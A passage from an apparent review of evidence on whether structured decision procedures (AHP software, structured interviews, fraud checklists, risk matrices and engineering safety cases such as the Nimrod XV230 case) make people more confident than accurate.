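- Ana: 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.56
- Ben: 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3/4 = 0.44

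The software also warns users about contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

In *The Impact of DSS Use and Information Load on Errors*, Williams, Dennis and colleagues (2008) asked 64 business students to choose one of four university applicants. Three admissions officers had confirmed that one applicant was clearly the best. The students were supposed to consider only grades and test scores, but the files also contained irrelevant details, such as the applicant's planned major. Half the students saw seven criteria and half saw nine. Within each half, 16 students used AHP software and 16 used pencil and paper. All had taken a one-hour class on the method.

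| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice, seven criteria | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Right choice, nine criteria | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |
| Weight on the two relevant criteria, seven criteria | 67 out of 100 | 80 out of 100 |
| Weight on the two relevant criteria, nine criteria | 65 out of 100 | 77 out of 100 |
| Average time | 7 minutes | 35 minutes |

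Across the two tasks, each group was right 21 times out of 32, so the extra 28 minutes did not improve overall accuracy. The tool seemed to lower accuracy on the task with seven criteria and raise it on the task with nine. This difference between the tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the groups were small, and a standard exact test on each task separately gives p-values of about 0.22 and 0.29.

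The weights students gave the criteria are another reason to be careful about the reversal. Without the tool, two more irrelevant criteria apparently cut right choices from 14 to 7, yet students gave the relevant criteria almost the same weight in both cases. If the extra information had confused them that badly, the weights should have differed more. Chance may have made the seven-criteria group look unusually good or the nine-criteria group unusually bad.

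Tool users gave more weight to the criteria that mattered, but they chose no better overall. Williams and colleagues blame this mostly on mechanical errors, such as typing a comparison the wrong way round. Users have many chances to make such errors, because a full set of comparisons for four applicants and seven criteria has 63 entries, 21 between criteria and 42 between applicants. Using nine criteria raises the total to 90.

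The evidence for these slips is weak, however. Williams and colleagues inferred them from the answers and counted any wrong choice that fitted no other category as a mechanical error. Their tables are inconsistent on whether four or five of the tool users' 11 wrong choices were errors of this kind. The better weights may partly reflect how the experiment measured them, since the software calculated them for tool users, while the other students divided 100 points after making their choice.

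The students were beginners, and experienced users might do better. But Williams and colleagues expect them to make more mechanical errors, because people pay less attention to routine work.

### Were the tool's users more satisfied?

Hubbard and Samuelson cite this experiment as showing that AHP users were more satisfied with the result even though their decisions were no better. If they are right, the procedure raised something like confidence without raising accuracy.

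The working paper contains no such result. The three measures it lists are the weights on the criteria, whether the choice was right, and the type of error. After choosing, students filled in a short questionnaire that asked for their decision and their weights. In the discussion, Williams and colleagues refer to decision-makers' "increased confidence and satisfaction" but give no data for it.

Hubbard and Samuelson cite the journal version, *The impact of DSS use and information load on errors* (2007). Its abstract is almost identical to the working paper's and also contains no satisfaction result. The claim probably comes from that remark in the discussion, unless the article added a measure that its abstract omits. The experiment provides evidence about AHP users' accuracy but not their confidence.

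### The case for calling a method a placebo

Hubbard and Samuelson begin their "analysis placebo" argument, which does not depend on one experiment, by asking what users want from a decision method. Almost all would say they want decisions that turn out better, rather than just to feel better about the same decisions.

Hubbard and Samuelson argue that users' enthusiasm for a method is poor evidence that it works, because extra information and discussion can raise confidence without improving decisions. They compare a popular but ineffective method to brandy for a freezing mountaineer, who feels warmer because heat is leaving the body faster.

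The argument is a convincing reason to distrust testimonials, but it doesn't establish that any particular method is a placebo, because an untested method may still work. Establishing that a method is a placebo would require evidence that it raised confidence without improving performance.

In a laboratory experiment on decision software, Kahai, Solieri and Felo (1998), in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, found that people who took an active part in building the model and entering the data had higher expectations of success, but these expectations did not go with better decisions. Choosing a lottery ticket does not seem to create this illusion of control, but building a model is much more involving.

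Higher expectations also went with greater satisfaction, a better mood and less desire to think further before making the final decision. Less desire to think further could do the most harm, because a person who stops thinking early is less likely to find a mistake. But the experiment compared different ways of using a tool, so it does not show that people with a tool were more overconfident than people without one.

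*The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence* (Melone, McGuire and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment that compared people with and without a what-if planning tool. Participants played a game in which they managed a company's cash and other liquid assets for 24 periods. Everyone had graphs of past performance, and half could also use the tool. The researchers measured confidence in four ways at eight points during the game. In general, neither performance nor confidence differed significantly between the groups.

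The best-performing quarter of people with the tool were more confident than the best-performing quarter without it, and the same was true of the worst-performing quarters. The overall comparison did not show this difference. The extra confidence was unjustified among the worst performers, though the best performers may have deserved it.

Melone and colleagues also found that people overstated their confidence more when they reported it on a rating scale than when they gave it as a frequency. A company that asks staff to rate their confidence from one to seven may therefore find more overconfidence than one that asks how often they expect to be right.

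Other tools have improved decisions. *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, a 1988 paper, describes an eight-week business game played by teams of three in two classes of a strategy course. Only the teams in one class had decision software, and they made significantly better decisions. They were also more confident and said they had considered more alternatives, but neither difference was statistically significant. They took longer to decide at first, but this difference disappeared after the third week.

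Decisions clearly improved, but it is uncertain whether confidence rose, which is the opposite of a placebo effect. The main weakness is that the study compared two classes, so a better teacher or stronger students could have produced the advantage. Confidence may also have risen by too little for the study to detect.

Similar games gave mixed results. In *The Impact of Decision Support Systems* (1989), software did not significantly improve the teams' financial performance, satisfaction or confidence. In a follow-up, also called *The Impact of Decision Support Systems*, parts of the same software improved performance, but only in the second year of play. Two of the teams that were supposed to play without software had built their own informal tools outside the laboratory, which would have made the official software look less useful than it was.

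These studies give little support to a general rule that tools raise confidence more than performance. Davis and Kottemann's managers fit the placebo pattern, but the 1988 teams do not, and in the marketing experiment by Lilien and colleagues, better decisions brought no consistent rise in satisfaction. Across the studies, users were unreliable judges of whether a tool had helped.

### Procedures with a better record

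Hubbard and Samuelson support structured judgment. They recommend breaking very uncertain estimates into parts, training people to state probabilities, and using formulas fitted to past results. They criticize the most popular methods for having little in common with the ones researchers have tested.

Evidence from other fields supports using formulas to make decisions. In *Evidence-Based Strategies to Improve Workplace Decisions*, Dalal and Bolunmez (2016) cite a review of studies in medicine, education, finance and other areas in which mechanical methods of combining information beat expert judgment by about 10% on average. They advise managers to list the factors that matter, weight them, rate each option on each factor and add up the scores.

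That advice sounds a lot like AHP, which Dalal and Bolunmez mention as a related method, even though AHP is a suspected placebo in the other article. The source of the numbers may explain why a fitted formula works and AHP might not. A formula fitted to past results gets its weights from those results and applies them the same way to every case. An AHP user supplies both the weights and the ratings from judgment, so the arithmetic can be correct while the answer repeats the user's mistakes. We can therefore learn little about AHP from the 10% advantage.

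Some simpler steps have reduced overconfidence. Dalal and Bolunmez describe a 2004 study by Soll and Klayman in which people who were 80% confident were normally right only 30–40% of the time. With a strategy that indirectly made them consider how they might be wrong, they were right almost 60% of the time. That left them overconfident by about 20 percentage points, down from 40–50.

Managers can also compare a plan with similar past projects. In a 2012 study by Lovallo and others, people estimated a project's rate of return and then learned that their estimate was higher than the return on comparable projects. Of these people, 82% lowered their estimate, on average by more than half of the difference. The comparison made people less optimistic, which is useful if the comparison projects are relevant. Dalal and Bolunmez warn that managers may choose mostly successful projects, and recommend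 deliberately looking for failures.

Managers also have to use the procedure. Dalal and Bolunmez note that people often ignore complicated decision aids and rigid operating rules. Managers could easily ignore a 63-entry comparison outside a laboratory.

### Scored interviews and informal conversations

The strongest evidence that structure helps managers comes from hiring. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores each answer separately. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms a general impression.

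Researchers measure how well a hiring method works by the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a 2022 reanalysis of earlier studies, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated an average correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method they examined, according to HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*. They estimated 0.19 for unstructured interviews, about half the figure in an influential 1998 review.

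If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.42 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker about 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.19, the figure is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Structured interviews are therefore far from infallible, and HumRRO notes that results vary between studies. Huffcutt and Murphy note in *Structured interviews* that, in the same analysis, structured interviews also affected racial groups more evenly than other leading methods, including tests of cognitive ability and job knowledge.

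*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes surveys in which human resources executives believed in unstructured interviews more than in other methods, even when they knew that the evidence favoured structured ones. Hiring managers therefore seem to trust scoring sheets too little, which we would not expect if structure reliably made people overconfident.

Interviewers' impressions can be misleading. In 1979, a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season, from applicants it had already rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of medical school and a year of further training, these students' grades, clinical performance, honours and dropout rates did not differ meaningfully from those of the students the school had originally accepted.

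Dana and colleagues tested why people trust such interviews. In their first experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for a semester. The interviewers knew the student's earlier grades and had been told that these were the best statistical predictor. Most also predicted the grades of a second student they had not interviewed. In another experiment, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one.

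| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with actual grades, conducting an interview | Correlation with actual grades, watching an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Student's judgment without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Student's judgment with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Conducting an interview made predictions significantly worse. Dana and colleagues call this dilution, in which irrelevant impressions draw attention away from the one fact that matters. Watching an interview neither helped nor hurt. The first experiment used only seven sets of grades and the second used eight, so a few unusual students could have changed the correlations a lot. The evidence that interviews add little is stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

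In one group of interviews, the student being interviewed secretly stopped answering truthfully after the halfway break. Instead, the student answered yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. None of the interviewers exposed the trick.

Interviewers who received these answers agreed at least as strongly as the others that they had learned something valuable. Their average rating was 3.3 out of 4, compared with 3.0 for interviewers who asked the same kind of question and received honest answers. This difference could be due to chance. When Dana and colleagues described the methods to 169 other students, 57% said they would rather have a random interview than none.

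An interviewer who can ask anything can revise their account of the person to fit each new answer, and may never ask a question whose answer would contradict it. Fixed questions and separate scores reduce that freedom, which might explain why structured interviews predict better. However, Dana and colleagues did not test a structured interview, and they asked how useful the interview had been rather than how likely the prediction was to be right.

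*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel Vecchiola, 2016) reports two studies in which people who made hiring decisions predicted candidates' job performance from standardised test scores. Some of them also had information from an unstructured interview, and those who did were more overconfident.

According to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, managers chose between pairs of candidates whose profiles came from real airline employees. Managers who saw interview scores chose the better performer less often. In another experiment, students could bet on their predictions, and those who saw interview scores were more overconfident and lost more of their bets.

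These managers saw an interview score next to the scores for intelligence and conscientiousness. A score on a form can look equally trustworthy whether it comes from a validated test or a chat about favourite celebrities, but scoring an informal impression does not make the interview structured.

### Checklists for fraud

Auditors face a harder problem than interviewers because fraud is rare and the people committing it try to hide it. Many use checklists of warning signs, such as managers under pressure to meet profit targets or weak controls over who can move money. In theory, a list should stop an auditor from forgetting an important sign.

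Pincus (1989), in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, gave auditors an honest case and a fraudulent one. Auditors who used a questionnaire considered a fuller and more uniform set of warning signs than those who didn't, but they did no better on the honest case and worse on the fraudulent one.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*, studied 69 auditors using a real fraud that US regulators had pursued. Auditors who filled in a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those who had no checklist. Auditors who received a standard plan of audit tests designed less effective tests for finding the fraud than those who received no plan.

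Giving a low fraud rating is close to saying that one is confident the accounts are honest. These accounts were fraudulent, so the checklist appears to have made professionals more confident in a wrong conclusion. This is much closer to the suspected effect than anything in the AHP experiment, although a risk rating is not a stated probability.

Dilution could explain it. Suppose a fraudulent company shows 4 of the 40 warning signs on a list. An auditor without the list may notice two of them and worry, while an auditor with the list may notice all four but also record 36 reassuring answers, most of which are weak evidence of honesty. If she simply counts the answers, the company will look safe to her.

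A test on a fraudulent company can't show how a checklist performs on honest ones. Most companies are honest, so a checklist that lowers risk ratings for all of them might prevent many false alarms. Pincus included an honest case and found no benefit there, but one case of each kind is a small sample.

Better ratings alone might not have improved the audit plans. In Asare and Wright's experiment, auditors who saw a higher risk of fraud were more inclined to consult a specialist, but they did not plan more effective tests.

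### Risk matrices

Engineers and managers often score a hazard from one to five for likelihood and again for severity, then multiply the scores or look up a colour in a grid. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that these methods can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose the review board gives likelihood a score of 3 for anything from 5% to 20% and a score of 4 for anything from 20% to 50%. Severity gets a 3 for any loss between $100,000 and $1 million. The board then scores two hazards on a press:

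| Hazard | Chance in five years | Loss if it happens | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed guard | 21% | $110,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 | $23,100 |
| Hydraulic leak | 19% | $900,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $171,000 |

The expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. The leak's expected loss is more than seven times the jammed guard's, but the matrix ranks the guard first, so if the company can afford to fix only one, it will probably fix the wrong one.

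The mistake comes from the categories. A small difference in likelihood put the guard in a higher likelihood category, while both hazards fell in the same severity category despite a large difference in severity. A third hazard with a 6% chance of a $110,000 loss would score 9, the same as the leak, although its expected loss is only $6,600.

Cox also shows that a matrix can do worse than chance at ranking hazards when the more frequent accidents are the less serious ones. If every hazard on the board's list closely resembled either the jammed guard or the hydraulic leak, the matrix would wrongly order every pair that contained one of each, while tossing a coin would get about half of those pairs right.

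Defenders of matrices can reply that the example assumes the board knows the probabilities and losses, in which case it could multiply them and would not need a matrix. Boards often use scores because they have only a rough idea of the numbers, and a matrix can still separate a frequent, deadly hazard from a rare, trivial one. Cox's mathematics does not show whether a matrix leads to better decisions than an hour's discussion would, which is the fair comparison.

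Hubbard and Samuelson report that across more than 100 NASA missions, computer simulations and models based on past missions predicted costs, delays and the risk of failure better than scientists and engineers using a softer scoring method. The simulations used Monte Carlo modelling, which draws thousands of possible outcomes from estimated ranges. The comparison is Hubbard's own work, and he runs a firm that specialises in measurement and decision analysis, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

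Neither Cox's proof nor the NASA comparison shows whether scoring hazards makes people more confident. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of managers the same hazard descriptions and having only one group score them on a matrix. Both groups would then say which of two hazards has the larger expected loss and how sure they are. Pairs like the guard and the leak would be the most informative because the matrix supports the wrong answer in those cases.

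## Have safety cases and risk calculations made engineers too sure?

Before approving a reactor or an oil platform, engineers usually calculate how often its parts might fail, in addition to using a risk matrix. In many industries they also write a safety case, which argues from evidence that the system is acceptably safe. A regulator or customer reads the case and decides whether to let the system operate.

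Researchers have done few experiments on safety cases. Most of the evidence comes from accident inquiries, exercises in which several teams assessed the same plant, and tests of formulas for calculating how much confidence to place in an argument.

### Where safety cases came from

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the use of safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The practice spread in Britain partly because people were disappointed with detailed safety rules. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study by Graydon and Holloway (2016), describes a British committee that examined such rules in the 1970s. The committee found that firms complied without thinking and missed other ways to reduce risk. Rules also took so long to write that many were out of date when they took effect.

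Under the new approach, the company running a dangerous system had to assess the risks itself, choose its own precautions and show that they were adequate. Britain extended this duty to offshore platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and later to railways. In September 2002, new regulations required safety cases for military aircraft.

The theory came later than the practice. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on everyday argument and designed diagrams for laying out a case. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, describe the basic pattern, in which engineers make claims about a system and support them with arguments and evidence. For the press in the review board's factory, a small part of the case might be:

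- **Claim:** The press will not crush an operator's hand.
- **Argument:** Operators can reach the moving parts only by opening the guard, and opening the guard stops the press.
- **Evidence:** Technicians opened the guard 500 times while the press was running, and it stopped every time.

A full case for a complex system may contain thousands of such steps, any of which can be weak. In this example, 500 successes in a row are still compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a guard that fails once in every 170 openings. The argument also fails if an operator can reach around the guard, and the claim doesn't cover the risk of a hydraulic leak. A manager who reads only the conclusion won't notice any of these problems.

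### The Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006, the British surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official investigation and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

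The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

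In a 2013 speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that this effort had produced a large amount of paper asserting that the aircraft was safe but had missed obvious risks. One was the hot-air duct that later ignited the fuel. The safety case listed it as hazard H73. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73. At meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job.

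The ministry's team approved the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated H73 as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, George Baber, who led the team, said it had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed this had little reason to search for fatal flaws, so the safety case became a form-filling exercise. A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, but this did not change their belief.

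Thirty years without a fatal fire are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A fleet with a 2% chance of such a fire each year would still have a 55% chance of avoiding one for that long. The record is also weak evidence about the safety of a modification newer than the fleet, and British Aerospace fitted the Nimrod's permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989.

The engineers were confident before they started and the safety case failed to correct them, so the story does not quite match the idea that a procedure makes people surer. The safety case probably raised the confidence of its readers, because the review says BAE's presentation lulled the ministry's and QinetiQ's representatives into a false sense of security. Nobody recorded how likely these people thought a fire was, so the size of the change is unknown.

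BAE Systems replied that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt remains about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave thought it was more likely to have overflowed during refuelling than leaked from a coupling, but he had no doubt that the hot-air duct ignited it. The safety case's assessment of the duct was wrong either way.

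Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change them. He concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, though that is easier to say once the location of the fire is known. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and having the ministry write them itself. They should also be succinct and "document-lite", according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Lord Cullen, who led an earlier inquiry into a British rail crash, similarly called safety cases "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

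### Arguing for a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists this confirmation bias among her main criticisms of safety cases. Another is that engineers often write the case after finishing the design, when the analysis can no longer influence the design much.

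Leveson has also suggested that the bias spreads to regulators, who start to think like the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, described this suggestion in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs in the United States don't suffer from it.

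In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a message in a related discussion, the writer points out that some companies submit the same evidence for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require a safety case. The writer knew many assessors and had seen no systematic difference in how they worked. This is useful testimony from someone who knows the field, but it is not a measurement, and assessors would find it hard to see a bias that most of them shared.

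Another message describes a different bias, in which a reader may accept a safety case because it is long and because honest, dedicated people worked hard on it, even if it does not establish its conclusion. This could happen to a reader with no wish to believe the system is safe.

The psychological evidence gives Leveson some support. In Heath and Gonzalez's experiments, building a case raised people's confidence, but in Koriat and colleagues' experiments, writing a single supporting reason did not. A safety case is much longer than either exercise, and its writers know that an expert will check it.

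### Approvals that carry no information

A safety case can mislead even if nobody is biased. Rae and Rob Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, have studied this problem of false assurance. The strength of a safety case as evidence depends on how the safety work would have turned out if the system had been unsafe.

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 90% chance that an aircraft is safe. Careful reviewers would approve 99% of safe aircraft and 20% of unsafe ones, so their approval should raise the ministry's confidence to about 98%. Careless reviewers would approve 99% of safe aircraft and 95% of unsafe ones, so their approval should raise it only to 90.4%. The two approvals may look identical, so a ministry could mistake careless reviewers for careful ones and be 98% sure when it should be about 90% sure.

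QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, so it would have approved them whatever they contained. Its approval was therefore almost worthless as evidence that the case was sound. The ministry's confidence would have been just as unjustified if Nimrod XV230 had flown safely until retirement.

Writing safety cases also takes time. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their days writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. Even with an accurate safety case, the system could be more dangerous than if the engineers had spent that time on repairs.

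### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Safety cases often rely on calculations of how frequently something will go wrong. Nobody can directly check a prediction of one accident in 100,000 years, but researchers can ask several teams to analyze the same plant and see whether their answers agree.

The European Union funded an exercise of this kind, called ASSURANCE, between 1998 and 2001. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. Seven experienced teams from companies, universities and government bodies across Europe analysed an ammonia storage plant. They received the same documents and could visit the site and question the staff.

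Six of the teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. The organisers then found that some disagreements came from misunderstandings about the plant. For one pipe, for example, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. The organisers gave everyone the same lengths and hours of use, and the teams calculated again. These are some of the results:

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first attempt | With shared assumptions |
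|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Shared assumptions brought the estimates for pipes much closer together. They helped less with unloading arms, and the estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart. Lauridsen and colleagues say the remaining differences were mostly between tenfold and a hundredfold, except for the truck's unloading arm, but their figures also show larger differences for the ship's arm and the truck's tank.

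Even in the second round, one team estimated that the truck's unloading arm would fail about once in 480 years, and another estimated once in 6.7 million years. Whatever the true rate, at least one estimate was wrong by a factor of 118 or more.

The team with the highest figure had divided the accident into four possible causes, including a truck moving unintentionally and a badly connected joint. Published failure data existed for only one, so the team guessed the rest, and those guesses made up most of its total. Its estimate could be far too high, or the other teams may have left out causes that matter, as people did when they used incomplete fault trees. In this case, the more detailed analysis made the plant look more dangerous.

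The teams agreed much better on the order of the risks. All six considered a ruptured truck tank the least likely accident in the first round, and most put the ship's unloading arm at or near the top. The seventh team counted how many independent safety barriers would have to fail before each accident, a method that ignores how strong each barrier is. Its ranking was almost the reverse, with the truck tank among the most likely and the ship's arm among the least likely.

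A company can use a reliable ranking to decide what to fix first, but a town can't use it to decide how far from the plant to build houses. The teams calculated how far ammonia from a ruptured pressurised tank could spread at a concentration that would kill about 1% of people, and their answers ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. They disagreed partly because they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. For the plant's refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the entire contents would escape at once, while others assumed that an outer concrete wall would hold most of the liquid.

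These results show that some teams were inaccurate, but not that they were overconfident. A team that gave a figure of once in 6.7 million years might have admitted that it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of engineered systems in which each team stated a margin of error. These margins were much narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. They couldn't all have contained the true value, so at least some teams were too sure of their figures.

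Neither exercise included engineers who judged the risk without a formal analysis. Such engineers might have disagreed even more and been just as sure of their guesses. The exercises are good evidence that a calculated accident rate deserves less confidence than its precision suggests, but not that calculating it made anyone more confident.

### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew often enough for its record to be compared with people's estimates of its risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger, found that people at NASA disagreed about the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100. Managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000, which would mean losing about one Shuttle in 270 years of daily launches.

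NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in every 68. If the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. With a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Feynman spoke to the engineers after Challenger was lost, which may have made them more pessimistic, so the later flights are a fairer test. NASA lost one Shuttle, Columbia, in the 110 flights after Challenger, a rate still close to the engineers' figure. One loss is too few to show whether the true risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 300, and NASA had also changed the Shuttle's design. But even one loss is strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000.

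The managers, who were furthest from the hardware, were far too confident, but this doesn't show that a structured procedure caused their overconfidence, because engineers in the same organisation, with the same reviews and paperwork, made reasonable estimates.

### Calculating confidence in an argument

Assessors have to decide how far to trust a safety case, and several researchers have proposed formulas for calculating how much confidence it deserves. An analyst typically rates each piece of evidence, and software combines the ratings into a score for the main claim. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods. They first reproduced the published examples where they could, then made small changes to see whether the results still made sense. Nine methods gave implausible results. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the last had an example that was unsuitable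 for this kind of test.

One method gave an argument about 21 hazards a score of 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then changed the rating for one hazard so that the evidence strongly suggested that engineers had not eliminated it. The score fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the method. Good evidence on the other 20 hazards kept the score high, though a single hazard can destroy an aircraft.

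They then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as one. The system and the evidence stayed the same, but the score fell to 0.079 and the method rejected the argument. So an engineer could turn a rejection into an approval by dividing one well-controlled hazard into many.

Another method calculated 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. Graydon and Holloway found that raising that 85% to 99.9% gave a result of 90.0%, while lowering it to 0.1% still gave 86.4%. An analyst almost certain that the list was incomplete would therefore have received nearly the same reassurance as one almost certain that it was complete.

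There was little evidence on the other side. One method's developers presented it to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, and the other eight were neutral. These were opinions, not measurements of accuracy, and the experts may have wanted to be polite after the presentation. Another method's results differed by about one step on a five-step scale from the judgments of 31 master's students. But the students could have been wrong, and the method's developers had used the same students' judgments to set it up.

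Graydon and Holloway accept that a formula might work well on ordinary cases even if it fails on extreme ones, but say that proponents would need to test this with typical analysts and arguments. A useful formula should at least give similar results when different people apply it to the same case, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents.

Graydon and Holloway warn that readers may trust a precise number more than an equally uncertain verdict in words. This is plausible. They showed that some of the numbers are unreliable, but they did not test how the numbers affect readers' confidence.

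### Would other approaches do better?

People remember the Nimrod story partly because the aircraft crashed. Nobody holds a public inquiry into a safety case when the system works, or when the case leads engineers to replace a dangerous pipe before it bursts. Almost any safety method will therefore look bad if researchers study only disasters. To judge safety cases fairly, they would need to know how many equally confident cases described systems that turned out to be safe. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion, and one contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* notes that systems with poor safety cases often turn out to be acceptably safe.

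Disasters also happen where nobody requires a safety case. Haddon-Cave compared the loss of XV230 to three disasters that happened in the United States under other systems of oversight: the losses of two Space Shuttles and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Detailed rules, like safety cases, can encourage people to tick boxes, which is one reason Britain moved away from such rules.

Civil aviation is the best example for people who prefer detailed standards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that its systems met their safety requirements. The accidents have come from the requirements themselves, and engineers can't find a missing requirement by checking a system against the existing ones. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers did not deal with the danger that a single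 faulty sensor could cause.

This is a problem for safety cases as well. Their supposed advantage is that engineers have to explain why the requirements are sufficient, which might expose a gap. The Nimrod's engineers missed that opportunity, but one example can't show how often other engineers miss it.

### Searching for reasons to doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they have since developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. It requires engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and to record them in the case with the engineers' answers, so that a reviewer can see what they considered.

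For the press, one defeater might be that operators tape down the guard's sensor to save time. The 500 tests don't rule this out, because the press would have passed them whether or not operators do this. The engineers would have to observe operators at work or fit a sensor that operators can't bypass with tape. If they did neither, the doubt would remain in the case for the manager to read.

Assurance 2.0 also uses counterclaims. Engineers ask how likely the same evidence would be if the press were dangerous, not only whether it fits the claim that the press is safe. They can also build a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. The method directly addresses Leveson's criticism, and it addresses false assurance by exposing evidence that would have looked the same whether the press was safe or dangerous.

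In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single attribute can capture how much confidence a case deserves. They therefore do not reduce the result to one score, in which 20 well-controlled hazards could make up for a dangerous one.

Searching for defeaters could help, but perhaps only a little, because writing an opposing reason improved calibration only slightly in Koriat and colleagues' quiz experiments. Engineers under pressure could fill a safety case with doubts that are easy to answer. A manager might then see a hundred resolved defeaters and feel surer than before, even though nobody had thought of the one that mattered. Independent reviewers reduce that risk if they read the case, which QinetiQ did not do.

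### Direct tests of safety cases

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, reviewed the evidence for them and called it poor. They found many methods, notations and software tools but very little research on whether safety cases make systems safer. Reports from large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes", and the main review of effectiveness relied on earlier publications and interviews with practitioners. They do not conclude that safety cases fail, since engineers have rarely tested the alternatives properly either.

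Some experiments have tested smaller questions. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether the notation people use changes the structure of their safety argument. But a different structure does not necessarily make an argument more accurate, and the experiment was not designed to show whether anyone had become too confident.

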